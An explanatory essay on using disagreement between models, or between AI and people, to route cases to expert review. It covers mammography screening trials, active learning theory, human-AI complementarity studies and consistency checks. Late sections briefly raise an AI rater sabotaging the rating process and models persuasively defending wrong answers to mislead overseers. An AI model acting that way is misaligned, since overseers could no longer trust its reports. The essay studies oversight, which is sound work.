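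Total time also doesn't show whether the work has shifted from one group of staff to another. Kelly and colleagues point out that some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. Such a service could save radiographers' time but need more of its radiologists' time, and radiologists may be harder to find. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the number of arbitrations more than doubled.

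### What the arbitrators overruled

The two arms had very similar final results. In the table, the "before arbitration" figures count a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her.

| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
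| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% is true by definition, because screening found only the cancers that the original readers flagged. The AI's potential advantage is in the next two rows. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 of the 723 cancers, 17% more than the human arm's 403. After arbitration, the counts were 356 and 347. That difference of nine could easily be chance, so the study shows that the AI arm was about as good as two human readers, but not that it finds cancer earlier.

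The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of those cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The arbitrators overruled the AI's correct warnings of interval and next-round cancers about as often as its false alarms. The AI had flagged about 105 of these 371 cancers, and the arbitrators overruled 80 of those warnings, or 76%. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, or 74%.

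The other interpretation is that the warnings were too often wrong to act on. Only about 4% of the women whose warnings the arbitrators overruled had cancer, compared with 20% of the women they recalled. Further tests might not have found all the dismissed cancers, since some were probably too small to detect at the time.

Many of the warnings also flagged the right woman but marked the wrong location. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had not marked it correctly for 36 of those 84. Similarly, if a model correctly flagged a prescription as unsafe but gave the wrong drug as the reason, a pharmacist would check that drug, find nothing wrong and approve the prescription. Some of the AI's correct flags may also have been luck. It flagged 7% of women without cancer, and flagging women at random at that rate would pick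 out about 26 of the 371 later cancers.

Both interpretations are partly right. The AI had correctly marked at least one cancer in 48 of the 84 women, so the arbitrators discarded good evidence in more than half of these cases. But in 24 of those 48, the AI had also placed misleading boxes elsewhere.

The arbitrators often had information that the AI lacked. Three-quarters of the 93 women had mammograms from an earlier round, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The AI does not analyse earlier images, whereas radiologists worry less about an area that has looked the same for three years. The system also did not display its scores, so the arbitrators couldn't tell a confident warning from a marginal one. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box, adding earlier images to the AI's input and giving readers feedback on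 which of its warnings proved correct. They did not test whether any of these changes would save more of the correct warnings.

Readers may also be more sceptical of AI than of each other. In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed first readings by an AI or by another radiologist. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them who had done the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But they also dismissed 13 correct warnings from the AI. The study was small, with 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The AI also gave more false alarms than the human first readers, which is a good reason to be sceptical of it. Still, the experiments in which people deferred to an AI's wrong answers are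 not a complete guide to how experts behave.

Arbitration seems better at removing false alarms than at recovering missed cases. Baek, Oh and colleagues simulated a similar procedure for eye diseases in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026), using labels three specialists had already given. For age-related macular degeneration, the procedure corrected 64% to 94% of the AI's false alarms but only 3% to 30% of the cases the AI missed. A case the AI misses reaches the arbitrator only if the human reader spots it. The specialists also agreed less about this disease than about the other two in the study. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes the AI.

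### More warnings and a drifting threshold

Kelly and colleagues evaluated the same Google system on 115,973 women from five British screening services. They calculated that replacing the second reader with it would reduce screen readings by 46%, increase arbitrations by 60% and reduce total reading time by 32%. They also reported 18% to 20% more cancers detected, depending on the arbitration rule. But no arbitrators looked at these cases, so the increase is in cancers that at least one reader flagged. In Warren and colleagues' study, a similar increase of 17% fell to less than 3% after people arbitrated.

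Kelly and colleagues also ran the system at 12 London sites for about two months in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect any woman's care. They had used images from 2016 to set its threshold, the score above which it recommends a recall. They wanted its recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first human reader's.

| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
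| First service, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| First service, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Second service, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Second service, adjusted threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The adjustment met the target at the first service but not the second. The AI could still tell suspicious breasts from normal ones as well as before, with a 98% chance of scoring a breast with cancer higher than one without on both the old and new images. The X-ray machines had changed, and so had the human readers, who now recalled fewer women. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model by the same manufacturer.

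A sudden rise in disagreements can therefore mean that a threshold no longer suits the cases, even if both readers are as capable as before. Kelly and colleagues had to correct the threshold using recall rates because they did not yet know which women had interval cancers. This correction controls the number of false alarms and arbitrations, but it can't show how many more cancers a stricter threshold will miss.

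### Using AI to check agreed negatives

Replacing a human reader with an AI system saves time, whereas adding one to two human readers takes more time but can find cancers that both have missed. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tried adding AI to two radiologists in the screening of 15,356 women in Germany. A case went to the consensus meeting if either radiologist found it suspicious or the AI gave it the highest risk score, 10 out of 10.

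The programme found 115 cancers, 10 of which only the AI had flagged. Finding those ten took 861 additional consensus discussions, or 86 per cancer, compared with 13 per cancer for the two radiologists alone. Nine of the ten were invasive, all of a type with a relatively good prognosis. The AI gave a lower score to 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including 4 of the 12 triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive. Replacing one of the radiologists with the AI would therefore have been riskier than adding it, even though it might have found a similar number of cancers. The 115 also exclude any cancer that all three readers missed or that the consensus meeting dismissed.

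Another German study suggests that disagreements are much more likely to reveal cancer when the AI flags an examination and the radiologist doesn't than when the reverse happens. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists read 260,739 examinations with the help of an AI system. An alert called the safety net prompted them to reconsider certain examinations that the AI had classified as suspicious. They saw the alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations to consensus although the AI had tagged them as normal. Those led to 20 diagnoses, or about one in 400.

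A programme short of radiologists could use these figures to decide which disagreements to review first, but it would miss up to 20 cancers if it stopped reviewing the second kind altogether. The figures also don't show how many women had cancer among the 1,156 whose alerts the radiologists rejected.

### Allocating readings by risk

MASAI, a Swedish trial and the largest randomised test of AI in breast screening, used a different rule. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score before anyone read it. One radiologist then read the mammograms with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so its output could influence their first decision, before any arbitration. The control group had ordinary double reading.

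Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women:

| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI-supported group had 82 interval cancers and the control group 93. Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

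The trial mainly tested whether AI support would increase the rate of interval cancers. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval, an 18% increase, fell just within that limit. The result is good evidence that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, but much weaker evidence that it made them rarer, since a difference of 11 cancers between groups of this size could well be chance.

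Unlike the increase that Kelly and colleagues calculated, the additional 29% are confirmed cancers, so people had already accepted the warnings. This result does not show that risk scores are a better trigger than disagreement. MASAI used a different AI system in a different country, and its radiologists saw the AI's marks while they read. The trial also had no group in which disagreement between a person and the AI determined how readings were allocated.

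MASAI shows that an operator can decide how much human attention a case gets before any two readers have disagreed about it. The weak point then becomes the low-scoring cases, where only one person can spot the cancer if the score is wrong. The trial could measure that risk only because it followed the women for two years.

### What carries over to AI oversight

What screening shows about how people work with models should apply fairly well to a hospital pharmacy. A hospital that replaced one of two pharmacists with a model, or one model with a more sensitive one, could also see total work fall but disputes rise. Its experts could also reject a correct warning because the model gave a bad reason or none. The hospital should therefore record whether the model's reason was correct, as well as its answer, and tell the pharmacists how confident the model was.

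The numbers from breast screening apply less well to overseeing models. Fewer than 1% of the women in the Norwegian study had a cancer that screening found, and the readers' main task was to pick out those few without recalling thousands of others. An operator that uses models to answer questions needs a correct answer to every one, and a false alarm may take a few minutes of an expert's time rather than lead to a biopsy. Such an operator could accept many more doubtful warnings than the arbitrators in London did.

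The biggest difference is that in screening the correct answer eventually becomes known. An interval cancer, one diagnosed between screening rounds, is a delayed check on two normal readings that does not depend on any radiologist changing their mind. Such outcomes also let researchers measure whether arbitrators are accurate enough to improve on the AI.

In some uses of AI, later events also reveal errors, as when patients react badly to drugs, software fails or forecasts turn out wrong. Operators in these fields should record every agreed answer and every warning that an expert rejected, and compare them with later events. This takes some organisation even in medicine. The local databases at both London centres contained fewer interval cancers than national records indicated, and Warren and colleagues had to add cases from other years to make up the difference.

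The check may also come too late. Warren and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up, and they published results in 2026 for mammograms taken mostly in 2016. A company that replaces its models every few months would have retired a model long before learning how often it shared errors with its partner. The result could still show which kinds of case mislead models, but someone would have to run the new models on the old cases to see whether they make the same mistakes.

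Many of the judgements people might want from advanced AI, such as whether a research plan is sound, are never settled by a later event. The London study gives an idea of how much an operator could overlook in such cases. If Warren and colleagues had counted only the cancers found at the original screening, they would have known of 13 correct warnings that the arbitrators overruled, instead of 93, and would have taken the other 80 for false alarms.

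## Whether the method works once models exceed the experts

In most of the hospital examples, the pharmacist settled every dispute correctly. Suppose the models come to know more about drug interactions than any pharmacist does. Sending their disputes to a pharmacist can still reduce errors, but only under these conditions:

- At least one model gives the right answer.
- The pharmacist does better on disputed cases than a rule of always siding with the stronger model.
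- Disputes stay rare enough, and quick enough to settle, for the hours available.
- The hospital can check some of the agreed cases without relying on the pharmacist's judgement.

### At least one model has to be right

Suppose a learner is trying to find the dose above which a drug is unsafe. Experts have labelled 10 mg safe and 50 mg unsafe, so the cutoff could lie anywhere in between. Every cutoff in that range makes 5 mg safe and 60 mg unsafe, so if one of them is correct, those answers must be right and the learner has no reason to ask about them. Some of the cutoffs make 30 mg safe and others make it unsafe, so a label there rules out half the range.

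*Activized Learning* (2011) and *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) study methods of this kind, called disagreement-based active learning. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) notes that when a correct rule is among the candidates, a system that answers only where all the remaining candidates agree gives no wrong answers. But this requires agreement among every rule that fits the labels so far, and there may be infinitely many, so agreement between two language models is much weaker evidence.

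The guarantee no longer holds if no candidate rule is correct. Suppose the drug is also unsafe below 8 mg, because too small a dose leaves an infection untreated. Every rule with a single cutoff then wrongly classes 5 mg as safe, and because the rules agree, the learner never requests a label for that dose. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) reports that some early algorithms might never find even the best available rule in such a situation, however many labels they requested.

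Their remedy is to give every case a fixed minimum chance of being labelled and to weight the labels as in the audits described earlier. In tests on five standard datasets with a minimum chance of 10%, the method used 40% to 82% of the labels. Its error rates were either lower than with full labelling or less than one percentage point higher.

These savings are much smaller than the exponential ones possible with a perfect rule. Let η be the error rate of the best available rule, ε the extra error the operator will tolerate, and d a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that, on the least favourable data, any active learner needs at least on the order of

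d · η² / ε²

labels. Learning from randomly chosen examples needs on the order of d · η / ε². If the best rule is wrong on 5% of cases, choosing examples cleverly can therefore save at most about a factor of 20 on such data. Making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many labels, and the learner still ends up with a rule that is wrong 5% of the time.

### Guarantees that stop at the human's level

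A system can also use disagreement to decide when to ask for help before it acts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that imitates a person. It considers many models of how the person behaves and weights them by how well they have predicted the person so far. The program takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person. If one leading model gives a pharmacist a 70% chance of approving a prescription and the other gives 50%, the program approves it 50% of the time, rejects it 30% of the time, and asks the pharmacist the other 20% of the time.

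Cohen and colleagues proved that the program asks for help less and less often, and that events very unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million candidate models, it asked for help about 487 times in roughly 12,300 restaurant requests, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The limit they proved on how often it asks is far too loose to guarantee a number that low.

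The proof assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right about the person, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many contexts. Even if that assumption holds, the program learns only to act as the person would. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) has a similar limit. Its agent aims to avoid disasters nearly as well as a human mentor does, while asking the mentor for help less and less often. Neither result helps a hospital that wants better answers than its pharmacists can give.

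*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) avoids that ceiling by comparing models only with each other. Its algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and tends to accept it only if enough of the other models could plausibly have produced it. After a set number of failed attempts, it gives no answer. The risk stays comparable to that of the safest few models in the group, even if the operator doesn't know which ones those are. But if the safest models share an error, the algorithm can pass it on.

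For the method to work, a model that can work out the right answer must also give it. Refereed delegation needs one honest server for the same reason. If developers train two models on ratings from the same people, both may learn to give the answers those people like. An expert would then see the models agree even though either could have given a better answer.

### Break-even expert accuracy

With yes-or-no answers, exactly one model is right in every dispute. The stronger model is right whenever only the weaker one is wrong, which happens on a share p₁ − S of all cases, where p₁ is the weaker model's error rate and S the shared-error rate. With p₂ as the stronger model's error rate, disputes make up p₁ + p₂ − 2S of all cases. Dividing one by the other gives the accuracy of always siding with the stronger model:

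break-even expert accuracy = (p₁ − S) / (p₁ + p₂ − 2S).

An expert who decides every dispute has to beat this figure to be of any use. With the hospital's error rates of 10% and 5%, it is 68% if errors are independent and about 75% if their correlation is 0.3. It rises towards 100% as the gap between the models widens. In this table, the weaker model is always wrong on 10% of prescriptions:

| Stronger model's error rate | Break-even, independent errors | Break-even, correlation 0.3 |
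|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 68% | 75% |
| 2% | 84% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

In the bottom row, at a correlation of 0.3, nearly every dispute is a mistake by the weaker model, so the hospital should replace that model instead of paying anyone to read its disputes. Errors tend to become more correlated as models improve, which raises that share further unless the two models are equally accurate.

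When two models are equally accurate, the expert's break-even accuracy on their disagreements is 50%, however accurate the models are. If each model is wrong on 1% of prescriptions and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, they disagree on 1,386 of every 100,000 prescriptions. A pharmacist who is right on 60% of those disagreements would remove about 139 of the 1,000 errors that either model makes alone. An operator whose experts are weaker than its models should therefore pair models of similar accuracy.

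An expert can be worse than both models and still help. Suppose a pharmacist is right on 85% of prescriptions, disputed or not, while the original models are right on 90% and 95%. With a correlation of 0.3:

| Procedure | Errors left in 100,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 5,000 |
| Pharmacist decides only the disputes | 3,970 |
| Pharmacist decides every prescription | 15,000 |

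Full review was the safest choice when the pharmacist was perfect, but it is now the worst of the three. Having this pharmacist skip agreed cases improves the output and saves time. However, 85% may be optimistic, because disputed cases are usually harder. At 65%, the pharmacist would leave about 5,990 errors, more than the stronger model alone. The judges in the Disagreement Resolution experiments also fell slightly short of break-even.

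Letting the pharmacist answer "don't know" makes the task easier. If the stronger model's answer is used in those cases, the pharmacist reduces errors as long as more than half of the overrides are right. A program can apply this default, so the pharmacist doesn't need to know which answer came from which model.

The verdicts alone don't show whether an expert is accurate enough. Suppose an expert sides with the stronger model in 60% of disputes. The expert could be right every time, with the model wrong in the other 40%, or the model could be right every time, with the expert introducing errors in that 40%. To find out which, the operator needs disputes with known answers.

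### Where people still add accuracy

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people can help a more accurate AI. This Google DeepMind study tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker researched each sentence online 50 times, and its most common verdict was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people recruited online.

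For 280 sentences, at most 62% of the AI's valid runs agreed with its final verdict. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and people were right on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, accuracy reached 91.3%.

Practice may explain part of that last gain. The people who saw the evidence took part later, and some had already worked on earlier rounds. In a third round, after more practice, people without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and showing people evidence no longer made a significant difference.

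Even perfect reviewers could have reached only about 93.5%. More than half of the AI's errors were among the 1,638 sentences on which its runs mostly agreed, so nobody reviewed them.

The effect also depended on what the AI showed people. When it showed its evidence, reasoning and verdict, individual accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 71% to as much as 86% where the AI was right, but fell where it was wrong. Evidence alone raised accuracy to 79% where the AI was right and did not measurably lower it where the AI was wrong. A pharmacist might likewise do better with the two models' sources than with their arguments.

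Two follow-up studies in 2026 found much less benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with members of the public on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best way of combining them reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which could easily be chance.

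Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 human judgements on 3,957 safety-related items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always picking the correct answer when they differed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But no practical rule for choosing between them worked consistently. Across 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

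| Task | AI alone | People alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3%, or 91.3% with evidence |
| Mixed questions | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Safety-related items | 65.3% | 62.5% | No consistent gain |

People make different mistakes from models. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. The difference may overstate how much people can add on other tasks, because the researchers chose tasks that models found hard.

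Much of that difference also disappeared when people had AI help. When Sonnet suggested up to three candidate answers, people's accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini split questions into smaller ones, their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the falls. But overall accuracy changed by about two points at most, so an operator who tracked only that figure would have missed them.

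None of these studies tested specialists. A pharmacist would probably catch more drug errors than a member of the public, but might also have reasons to reject a correct warning, as the arbitrators in London often did.

### Keeping the number of disputes affordable

Two models that are each wrong on 1% of yes-or-no questions can disagree on at most 2% of them, so more accurate pairs tend to produce fewer disputes per case. Larger committees can disagree more often. An example in *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) implies that if 100 models are each wrong on a different 1% of cases, one model dissents on every case, even though the other 99 are right. If any dissent triggered review, an expert would have to read every case. Reviewing only the cases with close votes would avoid this.

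Label requests are guaranteed to become rare only if some candidate rule is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of cases, requests can keep growing in proportion to the number of cases it gets wrong, and *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. In that case, more experience doesn't reduce the share of cases that need an expert.

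Experts' workload can also increase despite more accurate models if there are more cases or each dispute takes longer. The improved models described earlier reduce the hospital's disputes from 10,080 to 1,070 per 100,000 prescriptions. But if the hospital then handles ten times as many prescriptions and each dispute takes ten times as long, the pharmacists' work rises from 5,040 hours to about 53,500. This problem is much less likely when a referee can narrow each dispute to a single step, as in refereed delegation.

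### Checking agreement without an expert

People who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to show that two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, using the superhuman chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns or castling rights can't change who is winning, so the score should stay the same.

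The scores differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 (0.09%) of 200,000 such positions. In another test, the researchers took 400,000 positions from real games, played the program's own recommended move in each, and found that its score changed by more than 0.5 in about 120. In one, Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to zero. A beginner can see that at least one of those estimates is badly wrong, though not which one.

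The checks need no expert time once someone has written the rules, so they can find very rare errors. A search designed to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many as random testing. Making the chess program search eight times as many positions reduced failures only three- to sevenfold. Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in language models' forecasts and legal judgements. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, was sometimes more likely to assign bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

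The hospital could list a patient's drugs in a different order and ask both models again. If both change from "safe" to "unsafe", they were both wrong in one of the two rounds. Passing such a test proves much less, because two models that give the same wrong answer in every order will also pass. On three of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions alone could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were false.

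Later outcomes can reveal such consistent errors, if the hospital can wait for them and trace a reaction to the right prescription. The hospital can check sooner using easier cases with known answers, but the models may share more errors on the hard cases that matter most. To test this, the hospital could sort the known cases by difficulty and see whether the shared-error rate at each level predicts the rate at the next. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% to 2%, a low rate on easy cases is weak evidence of a low rate on cases beyond the pharmacists' knowledge.

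### Reasons for optimism and doubt

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary after AI raters become better than people overall. They argue that models may keep particular weaknesses that people lack, and that a mixed team may be harder to exploit than people or models alone. They also argue that models will need to keep consulting people because human values change, and that a capable AI rater might learn to sabotage the rating process.

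Only the argument about particular weaknesses, and perhaps the one about exploitation, suggests that an expert can settle a factual dispute between stronger models. The argument about values supports giving people authority over some decisions, but that authority wouldn't make them better at judging a factual question in chemistry, for example. The concern about sabotage is a reason to want human checks, but it doesn't show that people would detect it.

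Shi and colleagues call complementarity a "feasible and important target" but acknowledge that their experiments don't show how it would work with superhuman systems. They suggest having AI produce evidence, tests or smaller questions that people can check, even when people couldn't have found the answer themselves.

Sceptics question both the checking models and the human judges. Gorbett and colleagues object that AI oversight assumes the checking model fails differently from the model it checks, and that researchers almost never test this. Goel and colleagues likewise conclude that growing similarity between models undermines AI oversight. Fluri and colleagues argue that people can't serve as a standard of truth for superhuman decisions. They therefore look for answers that must be wrong instead of trying to confirm which are right.

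So far, the evidence on factual questions favours the sceptics, except where the AI's confidence predicts its errors well. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, people did better than the AI on cases where its confidence was low. On Xu and colleagues' deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, although people were slightly more accurate than the model on one of the three sets. Disagreement between two models might identify the cases where people do better more reliably than one model's confidence does, but none of these studies tested using it to trigger human review.

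### A test with less skilled stand-ins

Researchers don't have to wait for superhuman models to test the method. Bridgers describes a "sandwich" design, in which the human raters are worse at a task than the AI and the AI is worse than experts. The raters stand in for future experts, and today's experts provide the right answers. Applied to disagreement-based review, the test could work like this:

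1. Two models answer a set of questions whose answers experts have already settled.
2. Researchers recruit several groups of stand-ins, such as members of the public, students of the subject, and specialists from a neighbouring field.
3. Each group settles only the disputed questions, with the same time limit and the same kind of help.
4. Researchers score all the final answers, including the agreed ones, and compare the errors left with those of the stronger model alone.

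Plotting residual risk against the gap in unaided accuracy between each group and the stronger model would show how quickly the method gets worse as that gap widens. The method stops being useful where the stand-ins' accuracy on disputes falls below break-even. Repeating the test with newer models would show whether that point moves and whether shared errors make up a growing fraction of the residual risk.

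If break-even accuracy is 75% and a group is right 80% of the time, the test needs about 440 disputes for an 80% chance of confirming that the group exceeds break-even. If models disagree on 10% of questions, getting that many disputes takes about 4,400 questions. Smaller studies could detect only large differences.

A rough version might need no new data. Shi and colleagues already have answers from people, Sonnet and Gemini on the same items. They could substitute the human answers wherever the two models disagree and count the remaining errors. Xu and colleagues have human answers to questions on which the model's lead over people ranged from about −2 to 32 percentage points, depending on the source. Running a second model on those questions would show which ones the method would have sent to people.

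Tests that use current models and questions with settled answers may still make the method look better than it is. People have already solved these questions, and models may have seen the answers in training, so shared errors could be rarer than on questions nobody has solved. Current models also usually have no reason to mislead the people checking them. Researchers could simulate such a motive by instructing one model to defend wrong answers as persuasively as it can. They could also use questions whose answers became known only after the models' training ended, such as the results of new drug trials.
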